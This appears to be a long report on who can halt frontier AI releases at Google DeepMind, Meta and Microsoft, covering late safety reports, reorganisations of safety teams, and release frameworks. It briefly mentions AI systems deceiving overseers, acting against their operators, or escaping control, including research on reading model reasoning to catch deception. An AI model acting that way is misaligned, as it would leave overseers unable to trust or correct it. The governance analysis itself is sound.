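Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public as a "preview" on 25 March 2025 and promoted it as its most capable model. Google did not publish a model card, which describes how a developer built and tested a model.

Google had promised such reports three times, according to *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025). At the White House in July 2023, it agreed to publish one, including tests for dangerous capabilities, for every major release that went beyond the state of the art. It accepted a similar code from the G7 governments that October. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, it also promised to explain how, if at all, governments and other outsiders took part in its risk assessments.

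| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 25 March | Google releases the preview without a model card |
| 2 April | A spokesperson says that Google tested the model before release and that a report is "forthcoming" |
| Mid-April | Google publishes a six-page model card |
| 28 April | Google adds a mention of outside testers, without naming them |
| Late June | Google publishes a longer report |
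| 29 August | British parliamentarians publish an open letter of protest |

The information about the late-April change comes from a timeline by PauseAI, the campaign group that organised the letter, and most of the other dates come from press reports. The letter's 60 signatories, including the former defence secretary Des Browne, called the delay "a troubling breach of trust". Nolan (2025) reports in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* that they also objected that the first model card had no real detail on outside evaluations and that Google would not confirm whether the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had tested the model. They asked Google to publish reports on a fixed timetable, name its testers and count a model as deployed from the day the public can use it.

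Google DeepMind replied that it was keeping its public commitments. Its spokesperson said the institute and other outsiders check its models, and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". But Google told TIME it had given the model to the institute only after the March release. Both statements can be true, but tests done after a launch cannot inform the decision to launch, even if they find problems worth fixing.

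The lawmakers' request about the word "deployed" pointed to a gap in the framework. Version 2.0, then in force, required approval of a safety case only for "general availability", and Google was calling this release a preview. A preview that anyone can use carries much the same risk as a finished product. Version 3.0 closed the gap 24 days after the letter by covering all releases outside the company. The letter may have helped, but the revision was long enough that Google had probably begun it earlier.

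The dispute is better evidence about publication than about testing. Google said that it had tested the model before launch, and none of the critics showed otherwise. None of the framework's four versions requires Google to publish its test results at launch, so the Launch Review forum could have followed the framework exactly and still let Google break the promise it made in Seoul. In its quoted replies, Google did not say who had let the launch go ahead without the report. The parliamentarians addressed their letter to Hassabis, although Google had made the promises.

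The same unit did better with Gemini 3 later in 2025. Google says in its progress report that it published a safety report with that launch, gave the UK institute early access and commissioned assessments from independent evaluators such as Apollo Research. Google DeepMind had the same corporate status both times, so its status cannot explain why the earlier report was late.

### The end of the weapons pledge

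On 4 February 2025, the day Google DeepMind published version 2.0 of its framework, Google deleted a list of "Applications we will not pursue" from its AI Principles. *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (Tiku and De Vynck, 2025) reports that the list was still online on 30 January. The list ruled out weapons, surveillance that violates international norms, technologies likely to cause overall harm, and uses that conflict with international law and human rights.

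Pichai had published the list in 2018, after many employees protested against a military contract called Project Maven. The Jersey Evening Post (2025) reported that the new principles instead promise "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to keep the work in line with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Employees could check the old rule much more easily, because it is easier to tell whether a contract is for a weapon than to prove that its oversight is not "appropriate".

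Press accounts do not identify who decided on the change, and Google's spokesperson referred reporters to the blog post that announced it. Hassabis and Manyika signed the post. They wrote of a "global competition" for leadership in AI, according to Fortune (2025), and argued that democracies should lead. Hassabis also defended the change to Axios, which, like his signature, shows that he supported it but not that he made the decision. Pichai had issued the principles himself, and they covered the whole company, including the cloud division that sells to governments, so it is hard to imagine that anyone removed the list without his approval.

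The unit's Responsibility and Safety Council judges projects against the AI Principles, so when Google rewrote the principles, it also changed the council's standard, without any need to replace its members or reduce its powers. In January 2025 the council would have had to object to a weapons project because the principles prohibited it. From February it could object only by arguing that the particular project lacked proper oversight or broke international law. Google signed a contract for classified military work in 2026.

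### What the unit gained and lost

The merger gave Hassabis a say in the model that Google puts into its products. Before it, Google Brain could build a model that DeepMind thought unsafe. Afterwards, one forum reviewed both groups' work under a framework that Hassabis and Legg had helped to lead. The unit also had far more people (about 6,000 by 2025, according to Wikipedia's *Google DeepMind* article) and better access to Google's computers.

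In return, DeepMind lost its distance from Google's products. Alba and Love wrote that people inside the company had typically seen DeepMind as a group whose ideas might have no direct use in those products. A research group like that can spend six more weeks on a safety problem without disrupting anyone's launch. Once the unit was building Gemini, every delay held up other parts of Google. Hassabis was responsible both for shipping the model on time and for holding it back if it was dangerous, and he reported to the person who most needed the product. He now had to settle much of the conflict between safety and sales himself, where before 2023 DeepMind could have argued it out with Google.

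Google could also withdraw these gains. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a DeepMind engineer who said that Google had been slowly moving reporting lines away from Hassabis even before he gave up the chief executive's title. The engineer also said that Google usually responds to a struggling project with a large reorganisation that reallocates computing power. This is one anonymous person's account, and Google denied that power was shifting from London to its headquarters in California. But the account fits the unit's legal position, since Google DeepMind had no contract that guaranteed it computers or staff.

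### The merger and the race after ChatGPT

Google was already competing with OpenAI before the merger, and that competition was a large part of the reason for it. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google declared an internal "code red" within weeks. Alphabet announced the accounting change in February 2023 and the merger in April. The merger therefore can't be blamed for everything that went wrong after it.

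Some of the pressure on safety clearly came before Google DeepMind was formed, so the new unit could not have caused it. In April 2023, as Google was announcing the merger, its employees were already complaining that it was compromising on misinformation and other harms to catch up with ChatGPT.

Late and thin safety reports were also common at labs with a different corporate status. OpenAI, which has no parent company, launched its Deep Research tool weeks before publishing the safety report. It then published none for GPT-4.1, saying it was not a frontier model. Meta's report on Llama 4 drew the same complaints as Google's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. If safety reporting worsened at an independent lab and two large technology companies within a few months, competition is a better explanation than the merger.

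The end of the weapons pledge is harder to attribute to the merger. Google could have dropped the pledge without a merger, because the principles belonged to the parent company. Hassabis and Manyika cited competition between countries, which would have existed anyway. A separate DeepMind might have pointed to the promise its founders obtained in 2014, but that promise had always been difficult to enforce.

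The merger itself made DeepMind's researchers build the product that Google was racing to release. If the two groups had stayed apart, Brain would probably have raced alone, and DeepMind's founders would have stayed out of the race but had little say over what Google launched. Whether the merger was safer depends on whether the founders used the say they gained to stop or delay any launches. When Google described the Launch Review forum, it gave no example of a model that the forum had refused or sent back. People outside the company can't tell whether the forum approves everything or whether engineers fix most problems before the meeting, as they would in a good process.

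## Google DeepMind without a chief executive, since August 2026

On 5 August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, its chief technology officer, took over daily operations as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai, and Google named no new chief executive. A month later Google moved about 90 people who assess the risks of its AI out of the unit and into global affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy. This move drew less attention than the leadership change but probably matters more for safety, because it affects who the assessors work for and how easily they can see the systems they assess.

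### How much changed on 5 August

Kavukcuoglu already reported to Pichai before the reorganisation. Pichai had made him Google's chief AI architect and a senior vice president in June 2025, according to Reuters' *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* (2025). As DeepMind's technology chief, he also reported to Hassabis. That second reporting line ended in August, and he now reports only to Pichai (Constantin, *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it*, 2026).

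Hassabis had also been withdrawing from the daily work. Constantin cites a Semafor report that Hassabis had spent a year handing Gemini and Google's consumer AI to Kavukcuoglu. 9to5Google's *Demis Hassabis no longer DeepMind CEO to focus on new AGI role* (2026) quotes his memo to staff, in which he wrote that the Gemini models had been in good hands with Kavukcuoglu and his colleagues "for a while". Zhao Ying's report for Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site, quotes Hassabis's biographer Mallaby as saying that the change only confirmed an existing arrangement.

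Hassabis therefore probably had little to do with the details of recent launches, but until August he could overrule Kavukcuoglu. Suppose again that testers find, two weeks before a launch, that a model can help a novice make a pathogen. Before August, if Kavukcuoglu refused to delay the launch, the head of safety could appeal to Hassabis, who could order the delay unless Pichai reversed it. Now the appeal would go to Pichai, who is also responsible for the sales that a delay would cost.

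### What a chair can decide without a board

A company's chair leads its board, runs board meetings, usually sets the agenda and sometimes has a casting vote. Google DeepMind has no board, so its chair has whatever powers Pichai chooses to give, for as long as he chooses.

The memos suggest that these powers are small. According to 9to5Google, Kavukcuoglu will "oversee" Gemini's development, frontier research, and the Gemini app and developer teams. Hassabis will work with Pichai on "strategic and global AGI matters" and "advise" Kavukcuoglu and the unit's other leaders. An adviser can recommend delaying a launch but can't order the delay. Hassabis is also Alphabet's new chief scientist, an executive job that doesn't come with a vote on its board.

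Hassabis may still have a lot of informal power. Alphabet's shares fell by around 5% on the news, as Nolan reported, although Jeff Dean's departure became public on the same day and investors may have cared more about that. If Hassabis resigned in protest at a launch, it would be very embarrassing for Google. But he can resign only once, and he has to learn about the dangerous test result in time to act. He has argued that influence over safety comes from taking part in daily decisions, most of which he has now handed over.

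There is one real advantage for safety. As chair, Hassabis can argue for a six-week delay without missing a deadline of his own.

Much of Hassabis's new work will be outside Google. Pichai wrote that Hassabis had been spending a lot of time "engaging externally", according to ITPro's *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis steps aside amid Google leadership shake-up*. In July 2026 Hassabis proposed an American-led body through which AI companies would regulate themselves, modelled on FINRA, the self-regulator for American brokers. Zhao reports that he has discussed it with politicians in several countries. With Shane Legg and James Manyika he also introduced the DeepMind Institute, which publishes essays on the consequences of AGI. If a body like FINRA had the power to punish AI companies, its rules would apply to Google whoever ran Google DeepMind. That would be stronger protection than anything the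 founders obtained inside the company, but no such body exists yet, and creating one depends on governments and competitors.

### How staff and Google read the change

Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that losing Hassabis as chief executive without getting a new one meant Google was partly absorbing the lab. One called it a "small step" in a trend that had been going on for some time, and said many people were upset about losing some of their separation from Alphabet. *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (Axios, 2026) reported that other staff saw a loss of influence because Hassabis had been a chief executive while Kavukcuoglu was only a senior vice president.

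A Google spokesperson disputed this, telling Nolan that power was not shifting to California, that Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay in London, and that DeepMind would keep its separate leadership and research autonomy.

The claim about California seems to conflict with other reporting. Kavukcuoglu and the head of an important coding project moved to Google's headquarters in Mountain View in 2026, according to *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by The Straits Times. The moves made sense because researchers from the two labs that merged in 2023 had kept working on separate continents, which complicated decisions and frustrated people on both sides.

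The promised research autonomy may well be real, but it has little to do with who decides on releases. The same was true of the "operational autonomy" that DeepMind's spokesperson described in 2021.

The reorganisation also came when Google was eager to release its next flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro. Google unveiled the model in May 2026 and promised to ship it the following month, but missed that date and another in mid-July, and still had not released it in August. Nolan counts three missed deadlines. Three engineers blamed Google's failure to prioritise coding, and some company sources blamed low morale, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*. None of them attributed the delay to safety, so the missed dates are not evidence that Google DeepMind held back a dangerous model.

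The delays show that Google wanted the new head to speed up the lab. Reuters' *Inside The Google Executive Moves That Led To its Big AI Reshuffle* (2026) reports that in April Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, told hundreds of employees that the lab had to move faster. Brin said his own role was to "poke and prod" Kavukcuoglu and the team. In August Kavukcuoglu told staff that the unit's mission to build AI responsibly had not changed, but that they had to operate with "absolute intention and velocity". Because he took over to end a delay, Kavukcuoglu will find it awkward to start another.

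Kavukcuoglu has some bargaining power. Noam Shazeer left for OpenAI and Oriol Vinyals left with Dean, so he is the only Gemini leader still at the company. Losing him too would seriously hurt Google. If Kavukcuoglu wanted to hold back a model on safety grounds, Pichai would have a strong reason to listen, whatever Kavukcuoglu's title.

### The responsibility team moves to global affairs

The Wall Street Journal first reported the 90-person team's transfer in August 2026, after seeing an internal email and discussions on a message board. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) dates the transfer to early September and describes it as part of a wider reorganisation.

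The team's work included some of the most important tests for a release. According to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which summarises the Journal's report, the team tested models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and studied how people interact with chatbots, including the psychological effects on them.

Some members feared the move would make their research less independent and threats harder to detect. They expected less access to the work of Gemini's developers, and without it they might not know which questions to ask. Some asked to transfer to research teams staying in DeepMind, and Google refused.

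Google replied that many of its teams work on safety and that bringing the responsibility teams closer together would strengthen "their ability to inform safety for our models and products". The refusals don't prove this was insincere. A company can't easily carry out a transfer if everyone affected can opt out, and some of those who asked may have preferred working in a famous lab. But the people who asked knew from experience how they got their information, and they thought they would lose some of it.

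Google DeepMind kept some of its safety staff. The research teams that the worried employees had tried to join stayed, and they probably include the people who study how to keep AI systems under human control. Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, who wrote the unit's 2025 account of its approach to AGI safety, have an essay on the DeepMind Institute's website about reading a model's written reasoning to catch deception. Legg, who leads the AGI Safety Council, also writes there. The essays are a sign that all three remained in the unit, but not proof of where each of them reports.

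If so, Google has split its safety work between two divisions. Google DeepMind keeps the research on making future models safe, while global affairs has at least some of the people who test whether the next model is dangerous. The approval step in the Frontier Safety Framework depends on these tests because it applies only once a model has reached a dangerous level. Other testers may have stayed at Google DeepMind, and Google's statement implies that the 90 were not the only testers.

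### Two moves in 2024

Google had reorganised its responsibility staff twice in early 2024. Its Responsible Innovation team, which reviewed projects against the AI Principles, lost its founder and leader, Jen Gennai. About 90% of the team moved to trust and safety, a group inside global affairs, according to Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*. The remaining 10% kept the team's name, according to BTW Media's *Google splits up a key AI ethics watchdog*.

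In April 2024 Google moved other teams in the opposite direction. Pichai announced in *Building for our AI future* that the responsible AI teams in Google Research would join Google DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled".

| Date | Who moved | Where they went | Google's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | About 90% of the Responsible Innovation team | Trust and safety, in global affairs | More investment in AI testing in one central team |
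| April 2024 | Responsible AI teams in Google Research | Google DeepMind | To be closer to the models |
| September 2026 | About 90 people in the AI responsibility team | Global affairs | To bring the responsibility teams closer together |

Some of the people who moved in September 2026 may have joined Google DeepMind in 2024, but the reports don't trace individuals. Google's reason for the 2026 transfer makes some sense, since global affairs already had most of the old Responsible Innovation team, but it would also have been a reason against the April 2024 move. Being close to other responsibility teams helps people share methods and avoid repeating each other's tests, while being close to the models helps them find out what the developers are building. Pichai thought being close to the models was worth a reorganisation in 2024, and Google's statement about the 2026 move does not explain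 why it had become less important.

Each of these moves takes up time, as people learn whom to ask for a model and whose approval they need. Management might have good reasons for any one move, but the staff could not prevent any of them.

### Access to developers and independence from them

A safety team needs the access to run unreleased models, read the developers' records and hear about new features early enough to change them. It also needs independence, meaning that the people who want the launch don't set the team's budget, tasks or promotions. Boeing and NASA have faced the same problem of giving their safety engineers both.

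Testers' access to information often conflicts with their independence from launch pressure. A tester who works beside the Gemini team learns a lot from ordinary conversation, but a manager with a launch date to meet may review their performance. A tester in another division has a manager without that deadline, but has to request access to the model and depends on what the developers remember to send.

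For example, suppose that five weeks before a launch, developers give a model a tool for searching chemical databases. A tester in the same unit hears about it that week and repeats the chemical weapons tests with the tool switched on. A tester in another division receives the model three weeks later, with a list of features that leaves out the tool. She runs the same tests on a weaker version than customers will get, and reports in good faith that the model is safe. Nobody pressured her, and being independent would not have helped her catch the mistake.

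Being in global affairs does make the team independent of Gemini's developers. The division's president is Kent Walker, whose work covers technology, policy and law, according to Google. He does not run the Gemini schedule, and Kavukcuoglu no longer controls the team's budget or promotions. If a tester finds that a model helps with pathogens, Walker could take the result straight to Pichai, and Kavukcuoglu could not stop him. Walker would have a reason to do so, because his division would have to explain a disaster to governments.

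Being part of global affairs could also affect what the team publishes. Global affairs tries to persuade legislators to adopt rules that suit Google. Suppose the team's researchers find that long conversations with a chatbot make some lonely users worse. A legislator could use that study to argue for restricting chatbots, and the researchers now work in the division that might have to argue against the restriction. Their managers could delay the study, narrow the next one or move the money to a different topic, without ordering anyone to change a result. None of the reports says that global affairs has done this, but a team that has to rely on its managers to act against their division's interests is not independent.

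The transfer therefore replaced one conflict of interest with another. Before September the team worked in a unit that wanted to launch models, and now it works in a division that wants governments to think well of those models. Both interests favor the same decision when a model is dangerous enough that releasing it would ruin Google's reputation. They differ for harms that are real but slow or easy to dispute, such as psychological ones. A policy division may have more to lose from a study of those harms than a group of engineers would.

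A company can give its testers both access and independence. It could have them report to a committee of the board and also give them written rights, such as receiving the final version of every model at least four weeks before launch, with the same tools that customers will have. Either measure would help without the other. Google may have given the team internal rights of this kind, but its public reply to the staff's fears did not mention any.

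### What to look for in Gemini 4

Gemini 4, which Google had not yet released when it announced the reorganisation, is an early test of the new arrangement. If its safety reports are as prompt as Gemini 3's, the transfer has not disrupted the process for publishing results. A late or thin report would be only weak evidence that the transfer had disrupted it, because the Gemini 2.5 Pro report was late even though the testers were still inside the unit.

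It is hard to tell from the reports whether the staff's main fear is justified. Google was already training Gemini 4 in early August, so the team could have done some of the testing before it moved. A report can also look thorough even when the testers have missed something, as in the example of the chemical database. It would be more informative to know how many days the testers had with the final version, whether they had all of its tools, and whether anyone rejected a request for access. A developer could publish all of this without helping a competitor.

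Changes to the framework would not necessarily reveal much either, because it no longer names the bodies that approve a release, and Google could change those bodies without editing the document. The transferred team was probably Helen King's. Google DeepMind listed her as a co-chair of the unit's Responsibility and Safety Council. If she moved with the team and kept her seat, one of the two people leading the unit's internal review would now work for another division, which might make the reviews more independent.

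Departures are hard to interpret because so many people were already leaving before August. Employees told Nolan that colleagues had left for reasons including higher pay at labs about to go public and frustration at falling behind. Alex Turner, who had worked on AI safety at DeepMind for more than two years, resigned in June over Google's contract with the Pentagon, so the reorganisation can't have caused his exit. A run of resignations from the transferred team would be more informative, especially if the people leaving complained about access.

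The remaining staff have also tried to gain some power. In May a group in London began campaigning for a union. Google declined to recognise it voluntarily and instead offered talks through ACAS, Britain's conciliation service. Some employees worry that managers in America will be less willing to negotiate. A union could protect people who speak up about a dangerous model, but it would not normally get a say in whether Google releases one.

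### Discovery Loop and Isomorphic Labs

On the day Hassabis changed jobs, Dean announced that he was leaving Google after 27 years to found Discovery Loop with Vinyals, Sanjay Ghemawat and Quoc Le, all senior Google researchers. Google said the two announcements were unconnected, according to Axios. Discovery Loop is a public benefit corporation that aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. Alphabet is a founding investor and will supply it with cloud computing.

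By resigning, Dean gained some of the independence that DeepMind's founders had spent years trying to negotiate. He told the New York Times that outside a public company, founders might make decisions that were not purely in the company's financial interests. Discovery Loop has its own board, and Pichai can't replace its chief executive on his own. Alphabet could still influence Discovery Loop as a shareholder, or through the price and supply of computing power. How much influence it has depends on its share of the votes and on the cloud contract.

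The legal form does not make Discovery Loop a safety organisation. Pichai, quoted by 9to5Google, described its purpose as to "accelerate discoveries in ML, science, and engineering". Its directors have to balance that purpose, which is about speed, against other interests. Automated machine learning research could also produce dangerous capabilities faster than people can test for them. The founders are free to give up profit for either caution or faster research.

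Isomorphic Labs, which uses AI to discover drugs, grew out of DeepMind but stayed a separate Alphabet company. Hassabis remains its chief executive, so the only company he now runs doesn't build Gemini. The Information reports that Isomorphic raised $600 million and signed billion-dollar deals with the drug makers Eli Lilly and Novartis.

Isomorphic passes the test that Alphabet's executives reportedly used to distinguish Waymo from DeepMind, because it has customers other than Google. A year's delay to one of its projects also would not disrupt Google Search. Alphabet has been willing to give a research group its own company when the group's delays would not hold up Google's main products. Delays to Gemini do hold up those products, so the group that builds it is where a separate board could do the most for safety, and also the group that Alphabet has the strongest reason to keep inside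 Google.

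## AI units inside Meta and Microsoft

Meta and Microsoft, like Google, build their frontier models in business units, so neither unit has its own board that could refuse a launch. The two companies differ in who can overrule the chief executive. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder, owns about 13% of the company but has roughly 61% of the votes, because most of his shares carry ten votes each and the public's shares carry one. He is chairman and chief executive, and he could replace every other director. At Microsoft, each share has one vote, no shareholder comes close to a majority, and the directors can dismiss Satya Nadella, the chief executive.

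If a chief executive insisted on launching a model that testers thought was dangerous, a worried Microsoft executive could go to the independent directors, who can stop Nadella. Meta's directors formally have the same power, but Zuckerberg could dismiss them for using it. His control could also help safety, since he could delay a model for a year without fear that angry investors would remove him, while Nadella would have less freedom to do so.

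### From FAIR to Meta Superintelligence Labs

Meta, then called Facebook, founded its AI research lab, FAIR, in December 2013 and hired Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, to run it. FAIR published its papers and much of its code, and had no product to ship. Its researchers built the first Llama language model, but after ChatGPT's release a new product group took over the work. Mark Zuckerberg has reorganised Meta's AI teams repeatedly since.

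| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| February 2023 | Zuckerberg creates a product group for generative AI, separate from FAIR |
| June 2025 | Meta buys 49% of Scale AI, a data-labelling company, for $14.3 billion, and its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, becomes Meta's chief AI officer |
| 30 June 2025 | Zuckerberg puts FAIR, the product teams and a new lab under Wang as Meta Superintelligence Labs |
| August 2025 | Wang divides the organisation into four: FAIR, products, infrastructure and TBD Lab, which builds the largest models |
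| October 2025 | Meta cuts about 600 jobs from the first three and spares TBD Lab |
| March 2026 | Meta sets up an applied AI division under its technology chief, Andrew Bosworth |

The 2025 overhaul followed the poor reception of Llama 4 that April. According to *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026), Wang won Zuckerberg's trust with a phone call and a memo, and the result was a bet of more than $100 billion. Meta's finance chief warned that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms". Meta's directors could question the plan in light of that warning, but they could not outvote Zuckerberg at a shareholders' meeting.

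The changes continued in 2026. Meta considered another restructuring around AI, which would have eliminated thousands of jobs, but dropped it because the AI wasn't good enough, according to an August report (Shanklin, 2026, *Meta reportedly abandoned an AI-focused restructuring plan*). In September, the company asked some applied AI staff to become managers again (*Meta Asks Some AI Employees To Become Managers Again In New Reorganization*, 2026). Meta Superintelligence Labs kept growing. It hired Luke Metz, a prominent OpenAI researcher (Fried, 2026, *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*), and in November Meta bought Conductor for the lab, a start-up whose app runs several coding agents at once (Dina, 2026, *Meta buys Conductor, the AI coding app that runs agents in parallel*).

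Zuckerberg made the final decision on launches throughout these reorganisations, but they changed whom the safety staff had to persuade first. In October 2025 Meta also cut jobs in the group that reviewed its products for privacy and other risks, and moved routine reviews to automated systems. Automated review may work well for routine cases, but someone still has to identify which cases aren't routine.

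### Why LeCun left

In November 2025 LeCun announced that he would leave Meta to found a company building "world models", systems that learn how the physical world behaves from video and other sensory data. He had argued for years that large language models would never lead to human-level intelligence, and Meta was now spending most of its money on them. He had also lost standing in the June reorganisation. Although he had won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, he had to report to Wang, who was 28. In an interview with the Financial Times in January 2026 he called Wang inexperienced and said that nobody tells a researcher like him what to do.

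LeCun left over the direction of research and his freedom to choose it. He has long dismissed the idea that AI could destroy humanity, so his exit should not be counted as a safety resignation. It is better evidence of how a corporate lab can lose its resources. FAIR worked for a decade on ideas that the rest of the company didn't need, but this depended on Zuckerberg's continued interest. Long-term safety research in a business unit has the same weakness, because it also earns nothing for years.

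### How Meta chose between open and closed weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines and remove its safeguards. In February 2023 Meta gave the first Llama's weights only to approved researchers, and somebody leaked them within about a week. That July Meta published the weights of Llama 2 for almost anyone to use.

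Zuckerberg gave his reasons a year later in an open letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He wrote that Meta did not make its money by selling access to models, so giving them away cost it little, and that it didn't want to depend on a competitor's closed system. He also argued that open models would be safer because many people could inspect them.

By July 2025 Zuckerberg was more cautious, writing in another public letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, that very powerful AI would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. The New York Times reported the same month that Wang and a few senior colleagues had discussed moving to a closed model, which would need Zuckerberg's approval. In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from Meta Superintelligence Labs, and kept its weights private, though it said it hoped to open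 later versions.

Zuckerberg may have meant what he wrote about safety, but Meta also had strong commercial reasons. Competitors could build on anything it published, and it was now spending far more on its models than it had on Llama 2. Both motives led to the same decision, so outsiders can't tell from it which mattered more. To test that, they would need a case where caution cost Meta money.

The change still makes mistakes easier to correct. If testers find a week after launch that a closed model helps novices make a pathogen, Meta can switch it off or add a filter. It could not do that with Llama, since thousands of people would already have copies. No later chief executive, board or regulator can undo a decision to publish weights, and at Meta one person controls that decision.

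### Who approves a release at Meta

Meta set out an approval procedure in its *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025, which covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta sorts models into three levels of risk:

- Critical: the model would uniquely enable someone to carry out one of the listed catastrophes, and no safeguard available for the planned release would prevent it. Meta stops development.
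- High: the model would help substantially towards such a catastrophe without being enough to make it possible. Meta does not release the model until safeguards have lowered the risk.
- Moderate: the model gives no substantial help. Meta can release it.

Researchers and product teams test the model and describe the risk that remains after safeguards. A leadership team then asks for more tests, requires changes or approves the release. The framework does not name the members of this team or give the safety staff a vote. If a model gave a novice workable help with a pathogen in tests two weeks before launch, it would probably count as high risk, and the launch would stop if the leaders accepted the testers' rating.

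Meta could use the word "uniquely" to argue that its model is not critical if a competitor's model already offers the same help. Google's framework allows a similar comparison with other companies' models.

With Muse Spark, Meta introduced a successor called the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which also covers loss of control, meaning an AI acting against the wishes of the people running it. The framework widens what Meta tests for but, like any company policy, gives nobody at Meta a veto over Zuckerberg.

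Bad rules can also pass a review by several departments. In August 2025 Reuters published parts of Meta's internal rules for its chatbots, which allowed them to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. The case concerned acceptable uses rather than dangerous capabilities, but it suggests that the number of people who sign off matters less than whether any of them has a reason to object.

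In November 2026 Wang called for a fundamental rethink of how the industry develops advanced AI, according to The New Indian Express' *Meta AI chief Alexander Wang warns humanity must rethink control* (2026). As Meta's chief AI officer, he can start that rethink at the company as long as Zuckerberg agrees.

### What "CEO of Microsoft AI" means

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, joined Microsoft in March 2024 as chief executive of a new division, Microsoft AI. Sina's *DeepMind联合创始人加盟微软* (2026), a Chinese repost of the 2024 news, cites a letter in which Nadella told staff that Suleyman would run Microsoft's consumer AI products, including its Copilot assistant, and report directly to him.

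Suleyman's title is like the one Hassabis had at Google DeepMind, with no board behind it. Nadella can change Suleyman's job without changing his title. He did so in March 2026, when he put another executive, Jacob Andreou, in charge of Copilot and left Suleyman to concentrate on building models.

Suleyman's new role is smaller than his previous one, but it may be better for safety, because delaying a model no longer holds up an assistant he also runs. He is still under pressure to show that his models can compete.

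### The superintelligence team and its promise to stop

Until late 2025, Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI, in which it holds a large stake, barred it from pursuing AGI independently and limited the computing power it could use to train a model (Fortune, 2025). A new agreement removed the bar. On 6 November 2025, Suleyman announced the MAI Superintelligence Team, which he would lead within Microsoft AI.

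Suleyman described the goal of Microsoft's superintelligence team as "humanist superintelligence", which Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* defines as very advanced AI that always works in the service of people. In Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025), he said that such an AI had to be "subservient to humans". He told Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, that accelerating at all costs would be "a crazy suicide mission" and that Microsoft would put human control ahead of maximum capability. He later said that Microsoft would halt work on a system that might escape its control, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Will Halt Potential Rogue AI Systems, Says Microsoft AI Chief*.

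Few executives at large technology companies have promised as much, and Suleyman would lose some credibility if he broke the promise. But he made it in interviews, which gave nobody outside the company a right to demand that the work stop. If his team built a system that looked likely to escape control, he could order the team to stop, but Nadella could replace him or order the team to resume. The directors could overrule Nadella. A shareholder who disagreed with the directors could vote against them at the next annual meeting, which might be months away.

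Microsoft could halt one of its own models with much less disruption than Google or Meta could, because it also sells OpenAI's models and uses them in its own products. If Suleyman halted a Microsoft model, Copilot could keep running on another company's. That advantage will shrink if the team succeeds. *Microsoft 2.5* (Foley, 2026) reports that Ali Farhadi, who was leading the team by August 2026, described its long-term mission as self-sufficiency. Once Microsoft's products depend on its own models, Suleyman's successors will face the same pressure from product teams that Hassabis faced with Gemini. The other supplier's model could also be dangerous, and Suleyman's promise does not cover it.

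On 14 September 2026, Suleyman published a code of conduct for developing Microsoft's models. Herrera (2026) writes in *Microsoft AI chief* that the code sets out a chain of command and constraints, and emphasises human control of the models. In AI codes of this kind, a chain of command usually ranks the people whose instructions a model should follow. This helps keep a model obedient, but it doesn't specify which executive can stop the model's release.

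Suleyman also called for AI companies to tell "responsible third parties" how capable their models are. This could make a promise to stop easier to check, because an outsider would know when a model had become dangerous enough for the promise to apply. He listed practical obstacles to placing such evaluators inside companies, beginning with finding a neutral one. He declined to say whether Microsoft would join a safety pact that other labs were discussing.

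In November 2026, Suleyman called AI that improves AI a dangerous capability, while Microsoft kept racing towards the frontier and adding AI agents to Windows 11, according to *Really, really nervous* (Abhijith M B, 2026). The criticism is a little unfair, since an agent that organises someone's files isn't improving AI. A fairer criticism is that the general promise doesn't specify what result, in which test, would make Microsoft stop.

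### Microsoft's release procedure

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in February 2025, is more specific. It tracks three capabilities: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; and advanced autonomy, which includes automating AI research. The procedure runs roughly as follows:

1. Staff give the model general tests of reasoning, coding and similar skills, as an early sign of dangerous capabilities.
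2. If the model does well enough, specialists test the tracked capabilities in depth and rate each risk as low, medium, high or critical.
3. If a rating is high or critical, the developers add safeguards and the testers assess the model again.
4. Staff write a recommendation, arguing that the safeguards have brought the risk down to medium or low and that the benefits outweigh what remains.
5. The executive officers responsible for AI governance, or people they delegate, decide whether to approve the release.

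Microsoft commits to pausing development and deployment if it finds a risk it can't reduce enough, until it can. Google's current framework contains no such commitment. In the pathogen example, under Microsoft's commitment, the model could not be released until its rating had fallen, so the head of safety would not have to win an argument about whether six weeks was too long.

The last step also appears to place the decision outside the unit that builds the model. In a policy paper for Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023, Microsoft described a Responsible AI Council co-chaired by Brad Smith, the company's president, and Kevin Scott, its technology chief. If the officers who approve releases are these two or people like them, Suleyman would need the agreement of colleagues who don't answer to him. At Google, by contrast, the forum that approves launches is part of Google DeepMind. But Microsoft's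 officers still report to Nadella, and they can delegate, so the decision could end up with someone much closer to the product.

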